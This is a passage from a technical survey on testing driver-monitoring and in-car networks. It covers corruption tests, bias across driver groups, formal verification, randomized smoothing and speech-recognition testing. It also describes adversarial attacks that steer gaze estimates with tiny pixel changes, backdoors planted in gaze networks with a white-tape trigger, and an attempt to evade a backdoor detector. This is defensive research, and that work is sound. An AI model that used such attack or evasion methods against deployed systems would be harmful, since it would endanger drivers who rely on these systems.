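*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs only some of these tests and predicts the results of the rest. Of the 216 tests, one has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The program runs the 91 tests with at most two disturbances and records whether the network was right on each image. It trains a random forest on these records to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the disturbance levels, then uses the forest to predict the results of the other 125 tests.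 With four disturbances, 171 of the 1,296 tests are enough to train the forest.

TestifAI also shortens each test by processing the images in batches of 100 and stopping once the share of correct answers has settled. Running only the simpler tests cut the number of network runs by 58%, and stopping early raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% on four of the five tasks that Arif and colleagues tried. They measured these reductions for three disturbances.

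Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% in the estimates of robustness across combinations. The largest error in any region they examined was 10.9 percentage points, where all three disturbances were strong. TestifAI had run no tests in that region, which is where engineers most need to know whether the network fails. They chose the random forest's settings by comparing its predictions with real three-way results, which someone using the method to avoid such tests would not have. They recommend running a few three-way tests when engineers suspect that disturbances interact in ways that pairwise tests do not reveal.

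The five tasks involved handwritten digits, small photographs, objects on the road, traffic signs and pairs of written questions, and none came from a car cabin. The method would be easy to try on an eye-state network. Noise, brightness and blur, each set to zero or one of three strengths, give 64 combinations. TestifAI would run 37 of them and predict the results of the other 27. It is not known whether the predictions would hold for networks whose performance drops as suddenly as in Florez-Zela's benchmark. Testers would also have to exclude images too degraded for a person to see the eye. Arif and colleagues suggest using an image-quality score for this, but found that some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not.

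### Gaze and distraction on other recordings

Networks that detect driver distraction also transfer poorly between datasets. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) describes a network designed to cope with different sources of data. The network reached 96.8% on one distraction dataset and 94.3% on another, but still had difficulty recognising distractions across datasets, even when the types of distraction and the camera angle were the same. The review calls this a critical bottleneck.

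In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) trained five gaze-estimation networks on one public dataset, Gaze360, and tested them on another, GazeCapture. Average errors rose from 10 to 11 degrees on Gaze360 to between 16 and 19 degrees on GazeCapture for four of the networks, and to about 40 for the fifth. On a dashboard 70 centimetres from the driver's eyes, an error of 17 degrees is about 21 centimetres, enough to confuse neighbouring gaze zones. Some of the increase may come from the conversion of GazeCapture's labels into angles, which the study required. Neither dataset was collected in cars.

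Most public datasets of driver gaze label only the zone a driver is looking at and come from parked vehicles, according to *SGAP-Gaze* (2026). *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) explains that results are also hard to compare because studies use different targets, image sizes and measures of error. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that its model had lower errors than conventional networks on MPIIFaceGaze, a dataset it had not trained on, but that dataset shows people at laptops rather than drivers.

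Researchers often take the correct gaze direction from eye-tracking glasses, but the glasses can be inaccurate on the road. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2026), a driver wearing such glasses looked at the licence plates of other vehicles, and the glasses were off by 4.58 degrees on average over 41 scenes. At a distance of 20 metres, that is 1.6 metres, almost the width of a car. If a network's estimate differs from the glasses' reading by 4 degrees, testers cannot tell which is wrong. The figure comes from a single driver, and the error varied between sessions, so testers would have to check the glasses each time.

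### Differences between groups of drivers

Akgül and colleagues also labelled the people in both gaze datasets by ethnicity and gender; a network suggested the labels and a human checked them. On Gaze360, all five networks' errors were 0.8 to 1.5 degrees larger for people labelled Afro-American than for those labelled Caucasian. Errors were also 0.2 to 0.8 degrees larger for men than for women. Only 7% of the Gaze360 images showed Afro-American people, and 60% showed Caucasian people.

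The gaps changed with the dataset. On GazeCapture, one network's errors were 4.4 degrees larger for Afro-American people, while another's were 3.1 degrees smaller. The significance tests treat every frame as independent, although many frames show the same person, so they overstate how certain the differences are. Florez-Zela avoided this by resampling people instead of images. Still, all five networks erred in the same direction on Gaze360, and four of the five did on GazeCapture.

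Giving the smaller groups more weight in training helped only sometimes. It reduced the PureGaze network's gap between groups on Gaze360 from 1.5 to 0.7 degrees, partly because errors for Caucasian people increased. For the CrossGaze network, the gap grew from 0.8 to 1.2 degrees. Akgül and colleagues suggest that some groups may appear mostly in certain lighting, or that low contrast may make their eyes harder to read, and extra weight does not correct either problem.

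The clearest evidence on drowsiness detection is older. In *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) trained networks on three public datasets and tested them on 30,348 images from online videos of South African faces. Accuracy was between 85% and 99% on held-out images from the original datasets. On the South African images, it fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for the networks trained on two of the datasets. Skin tone may not fully explain the drop, because the videos also came from a different source.

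The third dataset's networks lost little accuracy overall, but their errors were concentrated among darker-skinned people. Ngxande and colleagues found this by arranging the test faces in a grid by similarity and colouring each one by the size of the error. The method needs no labels for ethnicity or skin tone, which are hard to assign reliably. Lighting changes how dark skin looks in a picture, and the widely used Fitzpatrick scale is biased toward lighter skin, according to *TrustSkin* (2025).

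Measurements for glasses and age are scarcer. *Technologies for detecting and monitoring drivers' states* describes a drowsiness detector that works less well on drivers in sunglasses because it cannot find their eyes or measure blinks, but this description does not show how often such a system fails. Akgül and colleagues did not compare people of different ages, or people with and without glasses. To measure such differences, testers would need a separate error rate for each group and enough people in each.

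Differences between individuals matter within every group. *Multi-Index Driver Drowsiness Detection Method Based on Driver's Facial Recognition* fits a threshold to each person for the eye aspect ratio at which an eye counts as closed, and these thresholds ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. A fixed threshold of 0.23 would misclassify a ratio of 0.20 as closed for a driver who needs 0.17, and a ratio of 0.25 as open for one who needs 0.28. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection* used 0.23 for everyone and recognised closed eyes in 24 of 27 people. A short calibration at the start of a drive could reduce such errors if the driver is awake at the time.

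## Attacks, proofs and statistical bounds

A network that copes with random noise may still fail on some other change of the same size, because a corruption test tries only a few of the possible changes. Local robustness concerns all of them. A network is locally robust at an image x, up to a distance ε, if its output stays the same for every image within that distance. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, write this condition for a network f as:

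f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

Two common measures of distance are the maximum distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If every pixel of a 256 × 256 grey image becomes one grey level brighter, the maximum distance is 1 and the Euclidean distance is 256. Gaze angles and key-point positions nearly always shift a little when the image changes, so testers of networks that output them have to allow a tolerance. For IEE's network, they could require that no key-point moves by more than 0.05, the level IEE treats as critical.

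The safe distance is the largest ε at which the network's output still holds. An attack is a search for a small change that makes the network fail. If an attack succeeds with a change of 4 grey levels, the safe distance is less than 4. If a proof rules out failures for all changes of up to 1 level, the safe distance is at least 1. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better one might succeed, and a proof attempt that runs out of time gives no bound either. Each result applies only to images near the one tested, so a proof for one photograph of an open eye does not cover another driver's eye.

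### Attacks on gaze networks

*Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the first attacks on networks that estimate gaze from ordinary camera images. The attacks could change each pixel only by a limited amount and tried to steer the estimate toward four target directions, each 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side. The table shows the average angle between the estimate and the target after the attack, so a smaller angle means a more successful attack.

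| Network | Up to 1 grey level | Up to 4 | Up to 16 | Up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 33.8° | 1.3° | 0.9° | 0.6° |
| RT-GENE | 41.7° | 14.6° | 3.5° | 1.3° |
| Gaze-Net | 57.4° | 49.2° | 26.9° | 1.6° |

A change of 4 levels out of 256 is hard to see, yet it brought Full-Face's estimate to within 1.3 degrees of an arbitrary target. In a car, an attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the network, and anyone with that access could probably disable the warning more easily. The results are more useful as evidence that the estimate depends on details unrelated to gaze. Xu and colleagues could even steer Full-Face by altering only the parts of the face outside the eyes, nose and mouth, though less accurately than by altering the eyes.

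CA-Net, which combines images of the face and both eyes, resisted much better. Its estimates remained about 37 degrees from the targets even when every pixel could change by 64 levels, a quarter of the brightness range. Xu and colleagues conclude that CA-Net is robust. But its estimates were about 50 degrees from the targets when pixels could change by only one level, so the larger changes must have moved them by more than 10 degrees on average, which is enough to confuse neighbouring gaze zones.

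CA-Net may also look robust because this attack suits it poorly. An attack's settings matter a great deal. With coarser steps, the same attack left Full-Face's estimate 8.9 degrees from the target instead of 0.6. Bacciu, Carta and colleagues note in *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that most proposed defences either are quickly broken by new attacks or had weaknesses in their original tests. A tester whose attack fails should therefore try several others before calling a network robust.

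### Proof by bounds and cases

A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties such as local robustness. It starts with the range of values that each pixel may take, calculates the resulting range for every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, the network classifies every image in the range correctly.

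These ranges are often too wide, because the verifier loses track of how the neurons depend on one another. Suppose a tiny network judges an open eye whose brightness may change by an amount d between −1 and 1. Neuron A returns d if d is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron B returns −d if d is negative and 0 otherwise. The network answers "open" if this margin is positive:

margin = 1.5 − A − B

Each neuron can reach 1, so the simple calculation gives a lowest margin of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the verifier cannot rule out a failure. But A and B are never active together, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If d is zero or more, B is 0, and if d is negative, A is 0. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the network answers "open" over the whole range.

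Every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such neurons give 1,024 cases and thirty give more than a billion. Larger networks tend to have more of these neurons, and increasing ε also adds to their number because a bigger input change can switch more neurons. Current verifiers reduce the work by enclosing each neuron's response between two straight lines, which preserves some of its dependence on the input. They split a case only when the bounds are too loose to decide it, so one good bound can settle millions of cases.

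Verifiers have become much faster on a well-known problem, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original checks of the networks' properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs in that year's contest settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes for each.

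### What size of network the tools can handle

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the contest's main track, each by either proving the property or finding a counterexample, an input that violates it. The table gives the winner's results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
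| Photographs of objects (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor objects, camera moved slightly | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The largest network has 138 million adjustable numbers, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were much harder, even though the two tested were tiny, because their calculations are more complicated than those of simple on-off neurons. DeiT-Tiny, which did best in Florez-Zela's transfer test on eye images, is also a vision transformer. Even the smallest network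 in that benchmark has 17 times as many adjustable numbers as the larger of the two tiny transformers.

The changes that the proofs cover can also be very small. In the moving-camera task, typical movements were 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a steering column moves much further whenever the driver adjusts the wheel.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network for small photographs classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly. For only 35% of the test images could α,β-CROWN prove that the network's answer was correct and stayed correct under changes of up to 8 grey levels. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 attempted proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

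Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. False proofs would be hard to detect on that task because its organisers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

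Proofs for interface networks are rarer. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) comes closest to driver monitoring. It extends local robustness from the key-points to the pose that software calculates from them, and tests the method on a pose-estimation problem of realistic size. The pose matters because a driver monitoring system acts on the head angle or gaze zone, and key-point shifts that are harmless individually may combine into a large error in the angle.

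One task in the contest resembles the filters that in-car assistants apply to requests. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier builds a box containing the numbers for many rewordings of a sentence and checks whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could say, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

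### Counting failure-free samples

All these proofs require the network's internal numbers, which suppliers often withhold. Sampling requires only inputs and outputs. If a network fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free samples to bring this chance down to 5%:

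n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 samples. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very strict for video. At 30 frames per second, it means one misread frame every five and a half minutes on average, so the software that combines the frames must tolerate single errors.

The formula fails if the samples are not independent, as with consecutive frames of one driver. Suppose the 30,000 frames come from 100 drivers, and the network's failures depend mainly on the shape of a driver's eyes. The frames then count as roughly 100 samples, and the network could still fail on up to 3% of drivers. With five drivers, the number in Florez-Zela's eye-image test, the network could fail on up to 45% of drivers even if the test found no failures.

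Samples that do not match conditions on the road cause a different error. Suppose only 2% of the 30,000 frames are from night drives, but 30% of driving happens at night. The 600 night frames can rule out only nighttime failure rates above 0.5%. If the network fails at that rate at night and never by day, it fails on 0.15% of frames in actual driving, 15 times the rate the tester thought the samples had ruled out.

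Testers also need new samples after they change the network. If they retrain it on a failure they found and run the same 30,000 frames again, the result is no longer evidence about unseen frames.

### Sampling around one image

Baluta and colleagues apply the same idea to the surroundings of a single image. Their program, PROVERO, estimates whether the adversarial density, the share of images within distance ε of the original that the network gets wrong, is above or below a threshold. In this approach, called quantitative verification, the tester sets the threshold, a margin and an acceptable chance of error. With a threshold of 1%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, PROVERO should return "yes" at least 95% of the time if the density is 1% or less, and "no" at least 95% of the time if it is above 1.1%. Between these two values, it may return either.

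Estimating the density itself can take a very long time. For a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a 1% chance of error, the standard formula requires more than 55 million samples, which would take over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for one large image network. PROVERO usually needs far fewer samples because it only determines whether the density is above or below the threshold. Baluta and colleagues report that it handles large networks within an hour.

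A low density does not rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one misread image, and one among a billion neighbours barely affects the density. Density and the distance to the nearest misread image can also rank two networks in opposite orders, because the network whose nearest misread image is further away may still misread more neighbours overall. In practice, Baluta and colleagues found a strong correlation between the distance at which the density starts to exceed a low threshold and the distances at which well-known attacks succeed. Testers can therefore use PROVERO to compare two closed networks, but not to prove that either is safe from attack.

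### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses samples to obtain a guarantee against the worst case. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. The guarantee holds up to this Euclidean distance:

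radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability of the most common answer. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If p falls to 0.5, the radius is zero.

A radius of 0.58 is very small for a whole image. A change spread evenly over the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 grey image can alter each pixel by 0.58 ÷ 256 = 0.0023, or about 0.6 of one grey level. If only one pixel changes, it can change by 148 levels.

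Shadows and sunglasses are far outside this range. A shadow that darkens a tenth of the image by 50 grey levels changes it by a Euclidean distance of about 16, or 27 times the radius. Sunglasses that change 2,400 pixels by 100 levels each produce a distance of about 19. The network's output may still be correct for such images, but the guarantee does not cover them. A larger radius would not solve the problem of dark lenses that hide the eyes completely, because the output ought to change to report that the eyes are not visible.

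Stronger agreement between the copies does not help much. If all of 30,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the formula for failure-free samples gives p ≥ 0.9999 with 95% confidence. The radius is then 0.93, still less than one grey level per pixel. More noise would increase the radius, but σ = 0.25 already changes a typical pixel by 64 levels. In Florez-Zela's benchmark, noise about a sixth as strong made two networks classify every eye as closed. Smoothing would give such a network a large radius because its answer never changes, even though it would miss every open eye. A guarantee that the answer stays constant is therefore useful only together with a measurement of accuracy. The network would also first have to learn to classify very noisy images.

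Speed is another obstacle in a car. Even ShuffleNetV2, the fastest network in that benchmark, would need almost 13 seconds on the small computer to process 1,000 noisy copies of a single frame one after another.

A more promising way to cover shadows is to describe them by a few values, such as position and darkness, and prove that the output holds for all combinations of these. One task in the verification contest does this for slanted handwritten digits. One network draws the slanted digit, a second classifies it, and the verifier treats the two as a single network. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems, 64 of them with a proof. For a cabin network, such a proof would only be as good as the drawn shadows, a weakness that simulated faces share.

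### A recurrent network with a passenger in the loop

Some interface networks process signals over time instead of single images. Bacciu and colleagues describe one from TEACHING, an EU research project on autonomous systems that respond to people. The network estimates a passenger's stress from signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. A second network uses this estimate to choose a self-driving car's driving style, such as relaxed or sporty. The new style affects the passenger's stress, which the first network then estimates again.

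The stress estimator is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state h from each moment to the next:

h(t) = tanh(W × x(t) + V × h(t − 1))

The vector x(t) holds the latest sensor readings, W and V are tables of numbers, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. Because each state depends on the one before, uncertainty can build up. If a verifier's range for the state widens by 10% at every step, it is about 117 times as wide after 50 steps, unless the limits of tanh stop the growth earlier.

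Bacciu and colleagues propose using POPQORN, a program that calculates upper and lower bounds on a recurrent network's output when its input contains noise up to a given size. Engineers would apply it to a reference set of recordings not used in training to find the largest noise at which the network still reaches a required accuracy. The car would offer sporty driving, which may need a calm passenger who can take over, only in conditions where the network met this requirement. Otherwise, it would use the relaxed mode.

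The fallback is the strongest part of the design because a wrong stress estimate matters only where sporty driving is allowed. But the study is a proposal and reports no measured robustness. Its bounds also apply only to signals near the recorded ones. In use, the way the car drives alters the passenger's stress and can produce sequences unlike any in the reference set. Testing the two networks together, with people in a simulator or a car, would show how often this happens.

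### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a network's output depend on a feature that should be irrelevant. It enters the network during training, either on purpose or by accident. *AGNES* (Dhonthi Ramesh Babu, Eiermann et al., 2024) gives examples of both. An attacker could manipulate the training so that the network classifies any traffic sign with a yellow sticker as a stop sign. Biased training images could similarly teach a network to read every sign in a rural setting as "animal crossing". In a cabin, a network might learn to treat anyone in sunglasses as alert because no drowsy driver in its training images wore them.

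Their tool, AGNES, looks for backdoors in image-recognition networks and did better than many existing methods in several case studies. Dhonthi Ramesh Babu, whose University of Twente profile describes work for Audi on KARLI, completed the Audi-funded doctorate in 2025. The doctorate also dealt with removing backdoors through strategic retraining, which trains a network further so that the irrelevant feature loses its influence. The project set out to test interface networks, but its results concern the planning of safe paths and networks that interpret road scenes.

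*SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on cabin-like networks. The researchers planted backdoors in gaze networks and, in one experiment, used a piece of white tape on the face as the trigger. Four people looked at the corners of a screen in turn. With the tape on, the network's estimates were on average 1.0 to 1.7 degrees from a direction the researchers had chosen in advance, wherever the person was looking. Without it, the estimates followed the person's gaze. In tests with digital triggers, networks with backdoors were about as accurate on ordinary images as a clean network, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed them.

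Many detection methods for classifiers do not work on gaze networks. Some test every class as the attacker's possible target, but a gaze network can return infinitely many directions. Others look for a few neurons that respond to the trigger, but in a gaze network every neuron in the last hidden layer affects the estimate.

SecureGaze instead trains a second network to make small changes to images so that the gaze estimates for different faces converge on one direction, whatever it is. A gaze network with a backdoor needs a much smaller change than a clean one, because the change only has to imitate the trigger. The search would otherwise tend to distort the eyes, because the gaze estimate is most sensitive to them. SecureGaze therefore limits changes to the most sensitive pixels, so that the search can also find triggers elsewhere in the image. It flags the gaze network if the average change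 is below a limit that Du and colleagues derived from ten clean networks.

The method detected 199 of 200 networks with backdoors but also flagged 5 of 40 clean ones. At these rates, if only 1 in 100 networks from suppliers had a backdoor, about 7% of the alarms would be genuine. An alarm should therefore lead to closer examination, such as checking whether the reconstructed trigger resembles a real object.

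To remove a backdoor, SecureGaze adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, labels them with the correct gaze direction and trains the network a little further. For one type of trigger, this reduced the average error on images containing the trigger from 14.8 to 3.6 degrees. It also worked for the tape, as the estimates for all four people again formed clusters that matched the corners of the screen. Finding the trigger took about 12 minutes, and the extra training took less than two.

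Du and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by planting backdoors that hide the pattern it looks for. Detection accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%, but the backdoors became much weaker, moving the network's estimates to within only 10.8 degrees of the attacker's target instead of 1.5. Large triggers, or several triggers with different targets, may be harder to detect. The method also needs correctly labelled images and access to the network's last hidden layer, so a car maker would need the supplier's help to apply it to a closed network.

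## Speech recognition in a noisy cabin

A cabin microphone picks up the driver's voice together with wind, tyres, the engine, the fan, music and other passengers. An assistant that works from a transcript receives only what the speech recogniser extracts from this mixture, so a recognition error affects every later step.

### What the microphone receives

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

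signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

In *CAVEMOVE*, Stefanakis, Kalaitzakis and colleagues (2025) measured the ratio in four cars, using a loudspeaker in the driver's seat to play a voice at normal volume.

| Condition | Ratio across the four cars |
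|---|---|
| Parked, windows closed, fan off | 16.2 to 21.8 dB |
| Parked, windows closed, fan at level 2 | −8.9 to 3.8 dB |
| 70 km/h, windows closed | −3.4 to 1.0 dB |
| 100 km/h, front windows open about 10 cm | −10.4 to −8.8 dB |
| 110 km/h, front windows fully open | −17.1 to −13.4 dB |

The fan alone can lower the signal-to-noise ratio as much as motorway driving does. In a parked Smart, the fan at its highest level brought the ratio down to −14.3 dB. These figures come from a single microphone in each car, and many cars have software that removes some of the noise before recognition. Music and passengers' speech are harder to remove because they also contain voices, and the ratio does not distinguish them from a steady hum.

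### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

If a driver says "navigate to Marienplatz avoid tolls" and the recogniser misses "avoid", the word error rate is only 20% (one deletion in five words), but "navigate to Marienplatz tolls" could send the driver onto the toll roads. If the recogniser instead outputs "Marien Platz" as two words, the error rate is 40% (one substitution and one insertion), yet the navigation system would probably still find the square.

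For Chinese, testers count wrong characters instead of wrong words. A low character error rate can hide frequent errors in place names. In *NIM4-ASR*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a recogniser they built for the Chinese car maker NIO on requests with place names from one city. It got 3.9% of the characters wrong, but 17% of the place names. When the software also searched a database of millions of place names for exact matches to the sounds it had detected, the character error rate fell only to 3.3%, while the error rate for place names fell to 12%.

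### Mixing noise into clean speech

Recording every sentence at every speed would take too long, so testers add recorded cabin noise to clean speech. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) gives the usual formula:

noisy recording = speech + α × noise, where α = √(10^(−ratio/10) × speech energy ÷ noise energy)

If the two recordings have equal energy, α is 0.32 for a ratio of 10 dB and 3.16 for −10 dB. The tester knows what the speaker said, so a program can compare the transcript with the script and count the errors.

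Simply adding noise to clean speech leaves out the reflections from windows and seats. Stefanakis and colleagues therefore recorded how a test sound travels from each seat to each microphone, and their software applies the measured effect to the clean speech before adding noise. The tester chooses a driving speed and a window position instead of a signal-to-noise ratio.

In *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to help car makers choose microphones. They combined 20 sentences with noise from three cars, each parked, at 60 km/h and at 120 km/h, and simulated 113 microphones. Louder noise raised the word error rate of the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but the microphone's frequency response made no difference. The researchers warn that Whisper's training data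 may have included these standard sentences, which would make the model unusually tolerant of a poor microphone.

Noise levels also matter. Xie and colleagues added noise to a fifth of their clean training recordings at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, so the noise was far quieter relative to speech than in any of the moving cars in the table. The comparison is rough because drivers raise their voices, but a test at 10 dB would be little guide to how well speech recognition works with a window open at 100 km/h.

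### Comparing transcripts with each other

A metamorphic test checks a relation between two outputs instead of comparing each with a known answer. The tester changes a recording in a way that should not affect the transcript, then checks that the transcript stays the same. *DeepCruiser* (2018) makes small changes to volume, speed and clarity, or adds faint noise. The recogniser's transcript of the original recording serves as the oracle, so nobody has to transcribe the speech by hand. However, the test misses errors that occur in both transcripts, such as a dropped "avoid".

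Some changes make a recording unintelligible, in which case a different transcript does not count as a recognition error. *ASTER* (2023) adds stuttering to recordings and flags a case if the similarity in meaning between the new transcript and the original text falls below 0.8. People then listen to the flagged recordings and make the final decision. About 31% of the flagged cases were false alarms. A similarity threshold may also miss dangerous errors, since two sentences that differ only in the word "avoid" share most of their words.

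*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) presents GATAS, which searches for ways to change a recording so that the transcript's meaning changes as much as possible while the recording still sounds like the original. GATAS found failures about as effectively as a method with access to the recogniser's internals, and listeners confirmed that the speech remained intelligible and natural.

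Differential tests compare several recognisers. *CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021) converts written sentences to audio with a text-to-speech system, gives the audio to each recogniser and checks each transcript against the original sentence. An error by the recogniser under test counts as a failure only if at least one other recogniser gets the sentence right, because if all of them get it wrong, the synthetic voice may be to blame. *ASDF* (2023) adds a second round, building new sentences around the words that caused failures, for example by using words that sound the same.

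This rule excludes some of the cases that matter most in a car. If every recogniser mishears a rare street name, the error doesn't count as a failure, even though drivers will ask for that street. Synthetic speech also causes false alarms, so a tester should have people read the failed sentences aloud before reporting a fault. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (2023) covers this problem.

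### Error rates on in-car speech

The best-known contest on real recordings is the ICMC-ASR challenge of 2024. It followed a smaller contest on cockpit speech (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *The ISCSLP 2022 Intelligent Cockpit Speech Recognition Challenge (ICSRC)*, 2022). The ICMC-ASR organisers recorded over 100 hours of Mandarin conversation in a hybrid car with a microphone at each of four seats (Wang, Guo and colleagues, *ICMC-ASR*, 2024). The recordings cover 60 combinations of road, speed, fan, music, windows and time of day.

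In one track of the competition, the 98 teams were told who spoke when. The winner got 13.2% of the characters wrong, about half the organisers' baseline of 26.2%. In the other track, the software had to detect who spoke when, and the winner's error rate was 21.5%, against a baseline of 72.9%.

In *AISHELL-5*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected faults in the recordings, published the corrected recordings and tested several existing recognisers. The columns below come from different recordings.

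| Recogniser | Character errors, speaking times known | Character errors, speaking times unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Paraformer, trained further on the car recordings | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Paraformer | 20.2% | 48.7% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| Whisper-Small | 50.7% | 65.7% |

Not knowing who is speaking seems to do more harm than choosing a weaker recogniser, except for Whisper-Small. The rates are rough because each test set contains only six speakers.

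Free conversation between passengers is harder to recognise than a command to the car. Xie and colleagues had people record typical cockpit requests and compared NIO's recogniser with six others. On commands such as changing a vehicle setting, NIO's recogniser got 1.9% of the characters wrong, while the others got between 4.2% and 8.8% wrong. On place names, NIO's error rates were below 5%, and the others' were between 7.1% and 17.9%. NIO had trained its recogniser on many such requests, which probably explains much of the lead. Xie and colleagues give no noise level for the recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how well the recognisers would work in a car on the motorway.

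The effect of accents on speech recognition in cars remains largely unmeasured. *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for The ICMC-ASR Challenge* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry, which has a component for Mandarin accents, but according to Dai and colleagues the speakers had no notable accents. On public test sets, NIO's recogniser got 0.6% of the characters wrong in one collection of standard Mandarin and 10.5% to 20.6% in Sichuanese, though the recordings differ in more than dialect. *EVA-Bench* (2026) is better designed to separate the effects of accent and noise. It tests 12 voice assistants on the same tasks with a French accent, with background noise and with both, but the noise comes from a coffee shop.

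### Whether mixed noise predicts errors on the road

People in noisy places talk louder and at a higher pitch, stretch their vowels and put more energy into the high frequencies, a reflex known as the Lombard effect. *On the Lombard Effect Induced by Vehicle Interior Driving Noises*, a laboratory study with 30 people, measured how driving noise changes the volume and frequency spectrum of read speech. Recordings made in a quiet studio don't contain these changes.

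For *The impact of the Lombard effect on audio and visual speech recognition*, Marxer, Barker and colleagues (2018) recorded 54 people reading the same short sentences in silence and with loud noise in their headphones. A recogniser trained only on ordinary speech mixed with noise did worse on the speech produced in noise, even after the researchers equalised the volume. A recogniser trained on speech produced in noise did better on such speech than one trained on ordinary speech did on ordinary speech. Tests that add noise to ordinary speech can therefore overestimate accuracy, because they omit the unfamiliar way people speak in noise, or underestimate it, because they omit the benefit of a louder and clearer voice.

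Marxer and colleagues review earlier studies in which people spoke about 15 dB louder in noise of 80 to 85 dB. That increase would raise a signal-to-noise ratio from −10 dB to 5 dB.

In *Influence of Lombard Effect*, Ogawa and Kobayashi (2009) tested whether mixing noise into clean speech reproduces recognisers' results on speech recorded in noise. Ten men read sentences and single words in an office while loudspeakers played noise from a railway station. The researchers then mixed the same noise into clean speech and compared the results. The mixtures gave accurate predictions when the men had heard the noise through headphones while recording the clean speech. This held for both noise levels, both kinds of task, and recognisers with and without adaptation to noise. Predictions based on speech recorded in quiet were not always accurate.

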